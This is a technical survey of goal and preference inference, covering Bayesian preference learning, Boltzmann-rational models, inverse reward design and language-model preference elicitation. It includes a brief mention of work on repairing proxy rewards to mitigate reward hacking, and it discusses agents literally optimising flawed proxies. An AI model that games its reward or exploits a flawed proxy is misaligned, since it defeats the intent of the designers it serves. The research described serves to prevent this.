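# Inferring people's goals with large language models and with classical Bayesian preference learning

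## What it takes to infer a goal with Bayes' rule

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. A machine needs it when acting for someone who has not given complete instructions, such as when a household robot tidies a kitchen or a program fills a grocery basket after a short chat. A few words or movements rarely make the goal certain, so researchers in psychology, robotics and artificial intelligence have long treated goal inference as a probability problem. The machine gives each of several candidate goals a probability and uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. In the classical approach, Bayesian preference learning, a designer writes the list of goals and a formula for human behaviour by hand. Large language models, which are programs that predict text, can now do part of this work by proposing goals in plain words and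 scoring how well a remark fits each one.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A shopping assistant is weighing two goals, "wants cocoa" and "wants noodles", and the shopper remarks, "I'd like something sweet." The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 40 of every 100 customers come for cocoa and 60 for noodles. Suppose also that a customer who wants cocoa makes this remark with probability 0.20, and a customer who wants noodles with probability 0.02. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a goal g after a remark u:

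P(g | u) = P(u | g) · P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) · P(g′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal on the list, and it makes the results add up to one.

| Goal | Prior P(g) | Likelihood P(u \| g) | Product | Posterior P(g \| u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants cocoa | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.87 |
| wants noodles | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.13 |

The first remark raised the probability of cocoa from 40% to 87%. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so 0.010 and 0.001 would give the same answer as 0.20 and 0.02. Now the shopper adds, "It has to fill me up," which a cocoa customer says with probability 0.05 and a noodle customer with probability 0.30. The old posterior becomes the new prior, so the products are 0.87 × 0.05 for cocoa and 0.13 × 0.30 for noodles, and the probability of cocoa falls to 53%. This calculation assumes that, once the goal is fixed, the first remark has no bearing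 on the second. In real conversation that is often false. A shopper who says "sweet" and then "sugary" has mostly repeated one piece of evidence, and an assistant that counts it twice will be overconfident.

Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule requires three things that the rule itself doesn't supply: a hypothesis set (the goals under consideration), a prior (their probabilities before the evidence) and a likelihood (the probability that a person with a given goal would say or do what the machine observed). *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) took the likelihood from a planning program. Someone heading for a place will probably take a short route to it, so an observed route is evidence about the destination. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked places it was heading for. They rated two places about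 equally while the path suited both equally well, and became sure once the dot took a step that suited only one. A Bayesian model that allowed for an occasional change of goal predicted these ratings closely, so people seem to infer each other's goals in roughly this way, at least in mazes. The hypothesis set, prior and likelihood are much harder to obtain outside mazes, and Ma and colleagues point out that no designer can list in advance every goal a person might bring to an ordinary conversation.

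### How correct arithmetic gives a wrong answer

Suppose the shop's noodles come in a sweet sauce, so noodle customers ask for "something sweet" just as often as cocoa customers do. The remark is then useless as evidence, and the probability of cocoa should stay at 40%. An assistant that still uses the ten-to-one ratio raises it to 87%. A second such remark, "the sweeter the better", raises it to 98.5%. More evidence makes the error worse because the assistant applies the same faulty likelihood to each remark.

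*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a subtler way to get the likelihood wrong. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, mistakes about which options a person had considered often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of mistake tested. The harm was concentrated in the tail of the distribution. In the worst cases, the robot interpreted the person's choice as the worst option available under the true goal, and moved its belief towards the opposite of the truth.

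A missing hypothesis does similar harm. Suppose the shopper wants ice cream, which is not on the list, and says "something sweet" followed by "and cold, please". Suppose also that the second remark has probability 0.005 from a cocoa customer and 0.001 from a noodle customer. The assistant now puts cocoa at 97%, because cocoa is the less bad of two bad explanations and their probabilities must sum to 1. If ice cream had been on the list with a prior of only 10%, and likelihoods of 0.20 and 0.30 for the two remarks, the same calculation would have given it 94%.

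*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a weakness even of methods that carefully track uncertainty, because they estimate which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is. One clue is the overall probability of the observation, which normalisation discards. Under the two-goal list, the request for something cold had a probability of less than half a percent. But any particular sentence is improbable, so a low probability means little without something to compare it with.

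### The Boltzmann-rational model

So far the likelihoods have come from nowhere. The usual classical source is the Boltzmann-rational model, which starts from a reward function r, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The probability that the person picks option c from a set C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options in C and β is the rationality parameter. Take a shopper for whom cocoa is worth 1 and noodles 0. At β = 0 the shopper picks at random, 50% each. At β = 1 the chance of picking cocoa is 73%, at β = 5 it is 99.3%, and as β grows without limit the shopper never errs.

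Ramachandran and Amir used a likelihood of this exponential form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) to compute a posterior over reward functions. They wanted a whole distribution because behaviour seldom singles out one explanation; even their four-state toy problem had at least three reasonable kinds of reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan applied the formula more broadly in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), treating demonstrations, physical corrections, switching a robot off and, in inverse reward design, even a designer's imperfect reward function as choices from a set of options.

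Bayes' rule can also use what a person says, provided that someone maps each possible sentence to the outcomes it describes. Suppose the shopper can say "something sweet" (cocoa), "something savoury" (noodles) or "anything" (either, with equal chance). At β = 2, a cocoa-lover says "something sweet" with probability 0.67, and a noodle-lover, whose values are the reverse, says it with probability 0.09. Hearing "something sweet" therefore raises the probability that the shopper prefers cocoa from the prior of 40% to 83%. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to write down the sentences and their meanings in advance, and real shoppers can say many more than three things.

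The choice of β matters. Suppose a noodle-lover grabs cocoa by mistake, and the assistant began with even odds. At β = 1 it still gives the true goal 27%; at β = 5 it gives 0.7%. More generally, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. They therefore advise guessing low when in doubt. Fitting β is better still, and they did this by asking people to act on a reward function the robot already knew. The reward must be known because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so β is otherwise not identifiable, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*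 (2023) notes.

A low fitted β can also be a sign that the hypothesis set is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues had a robot arm infer β together with the goal. When a person pushed the arm to keep a cup near the table, but the robot could not represent distance to the table, the push looked random under every available goal, so the inferred β was low. They concede that this sign becomes less reliable as the hypothesis set grows, because a rich set will usually contain something that explains a single push tolerably well.

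*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects several justifications for the Boltzmann formula. One is that it is the maximum-entropy distribution under certain constraints, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. The paper also describes a respectable alternative, the random-utility model, in which people pick the best option according to values that fluctuate at random. The more serious objection is that people err in systematic ways. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decision-making, but objects that a fixed β treats every departure from it as uniform noise. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that applying a Boltzmann model to people who were irrational in some other way hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person was short-sighted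 and walked towards a small nearby reward without "seeing" a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, that walk made sense only if the two rewards were nearly equal.

### What a language model can supply

A language model gives a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes how to calculate the probability of a whole phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, each computed given the text before it. Role-play likelihoods are based on using this probability in place of a likelihood written by a designer. For example, if the preceding text describes a person who wants cocoa, the probability of "I'd like something sweet" can serve as the likelihood that such a person would say it.

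The score a language model gives an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to factual questions, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. The average token score, a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The new context also changed how the answers ranked by score. A designer therefore cannot count on such shifts to cancel in Bayes' rule, as they would if they multiplied the score under every goal by the same factor.

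The other way to get a probability is to ask the model to state one. This needs no access to the output layer, and the model can state a posterior directly, without a likelihood. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how stated probabilities change with new evidence. Fifteen model configurations gave the probability of an everyday hypothesis before and after one further sentence that, according to human annotators, made it more or less likely. All fifteen moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In thirteen of them, the movement was smaller when the sentence was presented as something "someone said", as it should be for hearsay. Jhang could not tell whether the movements were the right size, because the annotations give only a direction.

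When the model gave a single number, its answers also clustered at the extremes of the scale. Asking for five weighted estimates instead reduced the clustering in every configuration. The clustering is a nuisance for any Bayesian use because a goal at exactly 0% or 100% stays there whatever the shopper says next, since zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

A model can give either kind of probability immediately or after writing out some reasoning, and for stated posteriors the difference is large. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior, a complete description of the likelihood and a series of experimental results. Without written reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from the exact ones after only a few results. With written reasoning, the best of the open models matched an exact Bayesian program wherever the answer had a closed formula.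 When a problem required numerical simulation, models that wrote out their reasoning still approximated too coarsely or reported simulation results they had never computed. Gemini 2.5 Pro got close to the right posterior once it could run code.

### Coherence, posterior fidelity and calibration

Probabilities can be good in several ways, and a system can achieve one without the others. One is coherence, which means obeying the axioms of probability. Suppose an assistant gives cocoa 0.6 and noodles 0.5 when the shopper wants exactly one of them. Filbry and colleagues use these two numbers to illustrate a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If the assistant's probabilities are used as prices, a ticket that pays 1 if the shopper wants cocoa and another that pays 1 if the shopper wants noodles cost 1.10 together, but the pair always pays exactly 1. When they collected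 probabilities for related forecasts in separate conversations, they could build Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within a single conversation the rate fell sharply, to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. An assistant that asks about each goal in a fresh conversation is therefore likely to get incoherent probabilities.

Dividing 0.6 and 0.5 by 1.1 makes them sum to 1, but it doesn't improve posterior fidelity, which is closeness to the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the same prior, likelihood and evidence. In the shop example, that posterior was 0.87 and 0.13. An assistant that answers 0.60 and 0.40 is coherent but has reacted too little to the remark. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of the exact probability divided by the model's probability, with each goal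 weighted by its exact probability. Here it is 0.87 × ln(0.87/0.60) + 0.13 × ln(0.13/0.40), or about 0.18; identical distributions would give zero. An assistant that overshoots and gives noodles only 0.001 scores 0.51, almost three times as bad. The divergence is asymmetric, and Filbry and colleagues chose this direction because it penalizes dismissing a hypothesis while it is still plausible.

Calibration measures how closely probabilities match actual frequencies. Among shoppers for whom the assistant puts cocoa at 87%, about 87% should want cocoa. In the earlier example of the shop with the sweet noodle sauce, an assistant that has no information about the sauce takes the prior of 0.40 and the likelihoods 0.20 and 0.02, and correctly computes 0.87. Its numbers are coherent, with zero divergence from what Bayes' rule gives for those inputs. Yet only 40 of every hundred customers who say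 "something sweet" want cocoa, so the assistant is overconfident by 47 points. An assistant can also be well calibrated but diverge from Bayes' rule. If it ignores every remark and always answers 40%, it is well calibrated across all customers, but its answers are useless for telling which of them want cocoa.

Testing only whether an assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly would not catch a faulty likelihood, meaning a wrong model of how people act given their goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much such a fault can distort the inferred goal in a closely related problem, where the machine keeps only the best-fitting reward function. The paper measures the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how people act and how the machine assumes they act. Its first theorem shows that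 when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small divergence can still come with a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof distorts behaviour at exactly the actions the machine observes, which human biases are unlikely to do. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a person who prefers chocolate more likely to choose vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence, so a better model of people gives a tighter guarantee. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption, but many of the natural biases they simulated satisfied it.

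## Inverse reward design and its hand-written likelihood

A robot's designer usually writes a reward function, watches what the robot does, and adjusts the function's numbers until the robot behaves well. This shows only that the function works in the situations the designer tried. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat the hand-written function, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. In their running example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the proxy contains no usable penalty for it. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the proxy literally, it may drive in.

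### The likelihood of a proxy

The hypothesis set here is a set of reward functions. Each is a list of weights w, one for every feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A route ξ with feature counts φ(ξ) is worth w · φ(ξ). The likelihood is the Boltzmann-rational model, applied to the designer's choice of which reward function to write:

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)]) / Z(w)

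In this formula, w̃ is the proxy, w is a candidate for the true reward, and M is the training environment the designer had in mind. E is an average over the routes that a robot optimising w̃ would take in M, with each route's reward calculated using w. The rationality parameter β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies, and Z(w) makes the probabilities of all possible proxies sum to one. In words, a designer probably writes a proxy that makes the robot do well in training by the designer's own standards.

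A small case with invented numbers shows how this works. The training environment has a long dirt path to the target and a short cut across grass, but no lava. The designer can write four proxies, with or without a penalty on grass and with or without a penalty on lava. The two that penalise grass send the robot along the dirt path, and the other two send it over the grass. The designer writes the proxy that penalises grass only. Take β = 1 and equal priors on three candidates:

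| Candidate true reward | Value of dirt path | Value of grass short cut | exp(value of dirt path) | Z(w) | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoids grass, indifferent to lava | 2 | 0 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| avoids grass and lava | 2 | 0 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| pleased with any route | 5 | 5 | 148.4 | 593.7 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The two grass-avoiding candidates tie, even though the proxy gives lava a weight of zero. If the prior had favoured one by three to one, the posterior would too. This is the right result because a lava penalty would have changed nothing in training, so its absence from the proxy is no evidence about lava.

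Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to the way people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. This inference depends on what else the speaker could have said, just as the inference in inverse reward design depends on which other reward functions the designer could have written.

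### Why the normalising constant does not cancel

The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over goals, so it is the same for every goal and cancels when goals are compared. Z(w) does not cancel, because it is a sum over proxies scored by the candidate w and so differs between candidates. Leaving it out of the toy calculation would give the "pleased with any route" candidate a probability of 91%, because its scores are high for everything. Dividing by Z(w) removes this advantage, since a designer who likes every route equally has no reason to prefer one proxy to another and writes each of the four with probability 0.25.

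The constant also depends on which proxies the designer might have considered. If three of the four had led to the dirt path, the observed proxy would be weaker evidence of a dislike of grass, and the "pleased with any route" candidate would rise from 22% to 28%. The robot has to guess this set of proxies, and a wrong guess is the choice-set error that Freedman and colleagues illustrated with the shopper and the peanuts.

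Computing Z(w) exactly is usually infeasible. With twenty features and ten possible weights for each, there are 10²⁰ proxies, and finding the routes each one induces requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies, plus the candidate under evaluation. The other sums over routes instead of proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward function is inferred from demonstrations. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. In the toy case this gives the exact posterior, because each route comes from two proxies. It gives a different posterior when many proxies lead to one route and few to another.

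### From a posterior to cautious behaviour

A robot that maximises expected reward under the posterior may still cross the lava. Suppose the hypothesis set also contains a designer who avoids grass and likes lava as strongly as the second candidate dislikes it. The average weight on lava is then zero, so the robot will cross lava whenever doing so saves a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest score across the samples is highest.

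Inverse Reward Design considers taking the worst case once for the whole route or separately at each step. In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was much more robust. The paper's explanation is that this version needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind of terrain, while the whole-route version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and the choice can change what the robot does. Suppose the left route beats the right by 5 under one sampled reward function, and the right beats the left by 1 under another. If rewards are measured relative to the right route, the left route's worst case is −1, so the robot goes right. If they are measured relative to the left route, the right route's worst case is −5, so the robot goes left. "Inverse Reward Design" compares three reference points. The average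 features of the training behaviour worked best, though the researchers expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

The main experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass; test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In one of the easier conditions, the robot had a feature that marked lava directly. In the other, it had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. In the harder conditions, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. It came either from a linear regression on 1,000 examples or from a classifier trained on the three safe terrains.

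Inverse reward design with cautious planning kept the robot out of the lava more often than following the proxy literally did, both in the easier conditions and in the regression condition. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target before the reward calculation began. The results don't separate the effect of the posterior from that of the cautious planner. They also don't show how real designers behave, since the researchers drew the proxies at random in the easier conditions and fixed the terrain values themselves in the harder ones. The paper acknowledges that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a giant pot of gold.

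### Getting more from the designer

A single proxy reveals only which behaviour the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking program. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, penalties on price and layovers are enough to select the right $7 flight, so her proxy contains no information about overnight flights. The paper's method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid flying overnight.

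The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty steers the program away from questions that she would answer almost at random. Short questions also make the normalising constant quick to compute, because the sum covers only the few reward functions offered.

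With simulated designers, as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did. Choosing questions for their information improved the results further. The simulated designers followed the same formula, with the same β, that the inference assumed, so the test favoured the method. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature absent from training, so they do not solve the lava problem.

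In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of the likelihoods. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward. A designer who copies settings from one environment to the next would break that assumption, much as a shopper does by saying "sweet" and then "sugary".

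This time real people wrote the proxies. Thirty worked in a grid world, and 60 worked with a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than tuning one for all the environments together, and it led to 69.8% less regret (reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour) in new environments. The researchers showed participants the desired route and asked them to reproduce it, so the studies measured skill at setting weights but not the harder job of deciding what to aim for. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two features or all five, the methods performed about equally.

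*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from a hand-written proxy reward function, but corrects it directly. People compare the behaviour of a system trained on the proxy with that of a reference system, and the method changes the proxy's rewards only where they were wrongly high.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for continuing to ask about preferences after deployment. It proves a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy fixed in advance must carry if a very capable agent maximising it is to perform above a safety threshold. The bound is inversely proportional to the best chance such an agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. If that chance is one in a million, the bound contains a factor of a million.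 The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. This is a strong assumption, since someone who hates lava on one map presumably hates it on the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to groups of outcomes that share a reward and argue that the requirement can still be prohibitive. One remedy they suggest is an agent that keeps learning the designer's preferences, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

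### A true reward outside the set, and people outside the model

Asking more questions cannot help if the hypothesis set does not contain the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives terrain as red, green and blue colour values. Probably no weighted sum of these three values represents what Alice wants. Mindermann and colleagues found in simulation that when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the hypothesis set contained only weighted sums, the program became confident but still made poor choices in new environments.

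One reply is to treat a low inferred β as a warning that the robot may be unable to represent the person's goal, as Bobu and colleagues proposed. In their examples, a person's somewhat shaky demonstration of a goal the robot could represent still produced a fairly high β. A flawless simulated demonstration of a goal it could not represent left the probability spread over all the goals at the lowest values of β. When β is low, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input. At β = 0, every goal predicts the behaviour equally well, so the posterior over goals equals the prior. The same check could in principle apply to a designer's β, but one proxy reward is very little evidence for estimating it.

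The other hand-written part is the model of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assumes a simple pattern of mistakes and leaves out systematic bias. In the simulations of *Human irrationality*, leaving a person's bias out of the model could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But modelling the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and for short-sighted people, even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped.

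A bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all of them, so watching the driver removed less than 1% of the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and watching this driver removed about half of the uncertainty. The robot gets this benefit only if it knows how short-sighted the driver is.

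It is less settled how accurate the human model must be in general. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person may depart from the standard models before inference goes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that very mild departures can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues' second theorem is more reassuring, but only for people whose choices respond to rewards in a sensible direction.

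### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a robot cannot avoid these assumptions by learning a person's biases and preferences together, however much data it has. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would remain possible, because some planner turns it into that same behaviour.

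A shopper who always buys cocoa might like cocoa and choose sensibly, hate cocoa and reliably pick what they hate, or want nothing and buy cocoa by reflex. All three explanations predict the same purchases, so observing more purchases cannot distinguish between them.

Scientists usually respond by preferring the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it must be roughly as complex as the behaviour or more so. An account in which the person wants nothing and acts by reflex adds almost nothing to that minimum. A realistic account, they argue, needs much more information, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's valuations of chocolate more than of wine. Simplicity also barely distinguishes a realistic account from one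 in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want.

Part of this argument rests on the conjecture that realistic accounts are much longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal evidence such as disagreements between cultures about what is rational. Similar reasoning also seems to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, and someone who thinks it can will suspect that the argument proves too much. The mirror image is harder to dismiss because it adds only two minus signs. Even so, a standard simplicity prior halves with every extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about a thousand to one. Whether the prior favors an account over its mirror image then depends on the programming language used to measure length.

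Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people routinely judge what others want and where they act irrationally, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but given a few of them, data may settle the rest.

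Inverse reward design already contains such an assumption, which is that β is positive. Replacing w by −w and β by −β leaves every probability in its formula unchanged, so without this assumption we cannot tell from the data whether a designer is competent or wants the opposite and reliably writes the wrong proxy. The condition in Hong and colleagues' second theorem plays a similar role. Both assumptions are much weaker than a complete theory of human bias.

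### What a replacement would have to supply

Any replacement for the hand-written formula must give the probability of a person's words or acts under each goal, on a scale that allows comparison between goals. Inverse reward design does this by normalizing with Z(w), which requires solving a separate planning problem for every alternative. A language model doesn't need this step because its token probabilities sum to one over all possible continuations, whichever goal the preceding text describes. But this doesn't make the probabilities match what people would really say.

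The replacement would also need to propose goals that the designer never listed, such as staying out of lava, and to detect when none of its goals fits. Finally, it would need an assumption about how people's goals lead to their behaviour, including their mistakes. Text could plausibly supply one, because people write a lot about what others want and the mistakes they make. But relying on those judgements is itself a normative assumption.

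## Language models that ask and translate while a classical model keeps the beliefs

The most cautious way to replace a hand-written likelihood is to change only how the machine handles words. The goal hypotheses are still lists of weights, and a conventional program still applies Bayes' rule to them. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking assistant this way in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. The assistant keeps a posterior over eight weights, for features such as price, carrier and number of stops, and updates it after each remark.

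Suppose a customer looks at three flights and says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. The choice alone fits a taste for JetBlue and a taste for expensive flights equally well. The wording favours JetBlue, because someone who cared about price would more likely have mentioned it. Lin and colleagues put both kinds of evidence into the likelihood:

P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

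Here u is the remark, θ the weights and M the set of flights on offer. The first term is the probability that a person with weights θ would use these words to pick out the flight they want. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the wanted flight, which is always the best one because β is set to infinity. A fine-tuned copy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, then scores how well the words identify that flight. The other term comes from a second BERT model, which scores how well the words describe the weights themselves, whatever flights are on offer. The researchers set α to 0.5.

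Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action term is 0.30 under both tastes, while the reward term is 0.20 for the JetBlue-lover and 0.02 for the lover of expensive flights. Averaging the two terms gives likelihoods of 0.25 and 0.16, so even odds become a 61% probability that the person is the JetBlue-lover. The choice alone would have left that probability at 50%, and the wording alone would have raised it to 91%, so averaging limits how much one phrase can change the result.

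To train and test the model, Lin and colleagues paired crowdworkers in a game. One player received a hidden reward function and described flights to the other. The 813 games produced 2,568 remarks. The researchers then measured how often the inferred weights picked the right flight from new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the action term alone and 57.8% for the reward term alone. Knowing three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest would have given 60.2%. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary customers' preferences would probably be harder to infer.

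The reward term helped most early in a game. Speakers kept returning to the same strong preferences, while each new set of flights tested different trade-offs. Even so, the assistant counts each repetition as new evidence. The method also needs thousands of example remarks for a single domain. Researchers later reused the flight task to train language models to imitate Bayes' rule.

### An interview with no posterior

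A general-purpose language model can work without the example remarks or the weights. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which GPT-4 interviews people and then predicts their answers to new questions. GPT-4 writes each interview question based on a description of the domain and the conversation so far. For each prediction, it receives the transcript and a new case and writes out the probability that the person would say yes. The method has no hypothesis set, and only the transcript carries over between questions.

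The study had 388 participants and three domains: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Participants had five minutes. Depending on their group, they judged examples that GPT-4 had made up, answered yes-or-no questions, answered open-ended questions, or wrote a paragraph about their preferences without any interview. For articles only, two further groups labelled examples from an existing collection.

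The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the answer the person chose. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues plotted the average gain in this score minute by minute and took the area under the curve, which rewards both fast and large gains. The interviews beat the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons by this measure and in 6 of 10 by absolute gain. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every domain, though the bread study was too small to confirm the difference there.

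For email addresses, predictions based on the participants' paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. People can describe their own preferences wrongly, and a system that treats the description as a specification makes the same mistake.

GATE's gains were smaller and noisier on a second measure, based only on whether the cases a person accepts get higher probabilities than those they reject. Li and colleagues suspect miscalibration, where the same probability means different things for different questions. GATE has no separate prior or likelihood, so nobody can trace such an error to its source. Li and colleagues suggested representing uncertainty explicitly, and all four later worked on a system that does.

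### One round of questions and updates

That system is OPEN, which Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested on news recommendation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. GPT-4 first lists ten topics that might affect which articles people read, such as politics or science, and ranks them by importance. Each topic gets a weight, whose prior is a bell curve centred on zero and is wider for higher-ranked topics. The prior therefore uses GPT-4's general knowledge to estimate how much people differ over a topic, without assuming whether this particular reader likes it.

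The program then starts each round by picking the question with the highest expected information gain. There are 990 possible questions, each comparing two different pairs of topics that may have one topic in common. If the question compares politics and science with sport and food, for example, GPT-4 puts it into words and invents a headline and a one-sentence summary for each pair, so that the reader compares two plausible articles instead of two lists of features.

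The reader picks option A, politics and science. The likelihood of that choice comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options with β = 1:

P(A | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ·B − θ·A))

OPEN can't compute an exact posterior over ten continuous weights, so it approximates one with many hypothetical readers, each with a complete list of weights. Suppose there are only two, equally probable at first. The first has a weight of 1 on politics and 0.5 on science, the second has −0.5 on politics and 0.5 on sport, and all their other weights are zero. The first would choose A with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.27, so after the user clicks A, the first reader's probability rises from 50% to 75%. The average weight on politics rises from 0.25 to 0.63, and the average weight on science from 0.25 to 0.38.

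The program then fits a bell curve to the reweighted sample readers, draws new ones from it and starts the next round. This step is only approximately Bayesian. If the evidence pointed to two quite different kinds of reader, a single bell curve could not represent them separately. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 scores each one on the ten topics, and the weights turn those scores into a prediction.

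In the user study, people answered questions for five minutes and then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. Each of six combinations of questioner and predictor had between 39 and 48 participants. The score was again an area under a curve, this time of the gain in accuracy. It was highest when OPEN both chose the questions and made the predictions. It was lower when GPT-4 made the predictions from answers to OPEN's questions, and also when GPT-4 chose the pairwise questions. It was significantly lower when participants read the raw feature lists without GPT-4's wording, and one of these participants reported being "thoroughly confused".

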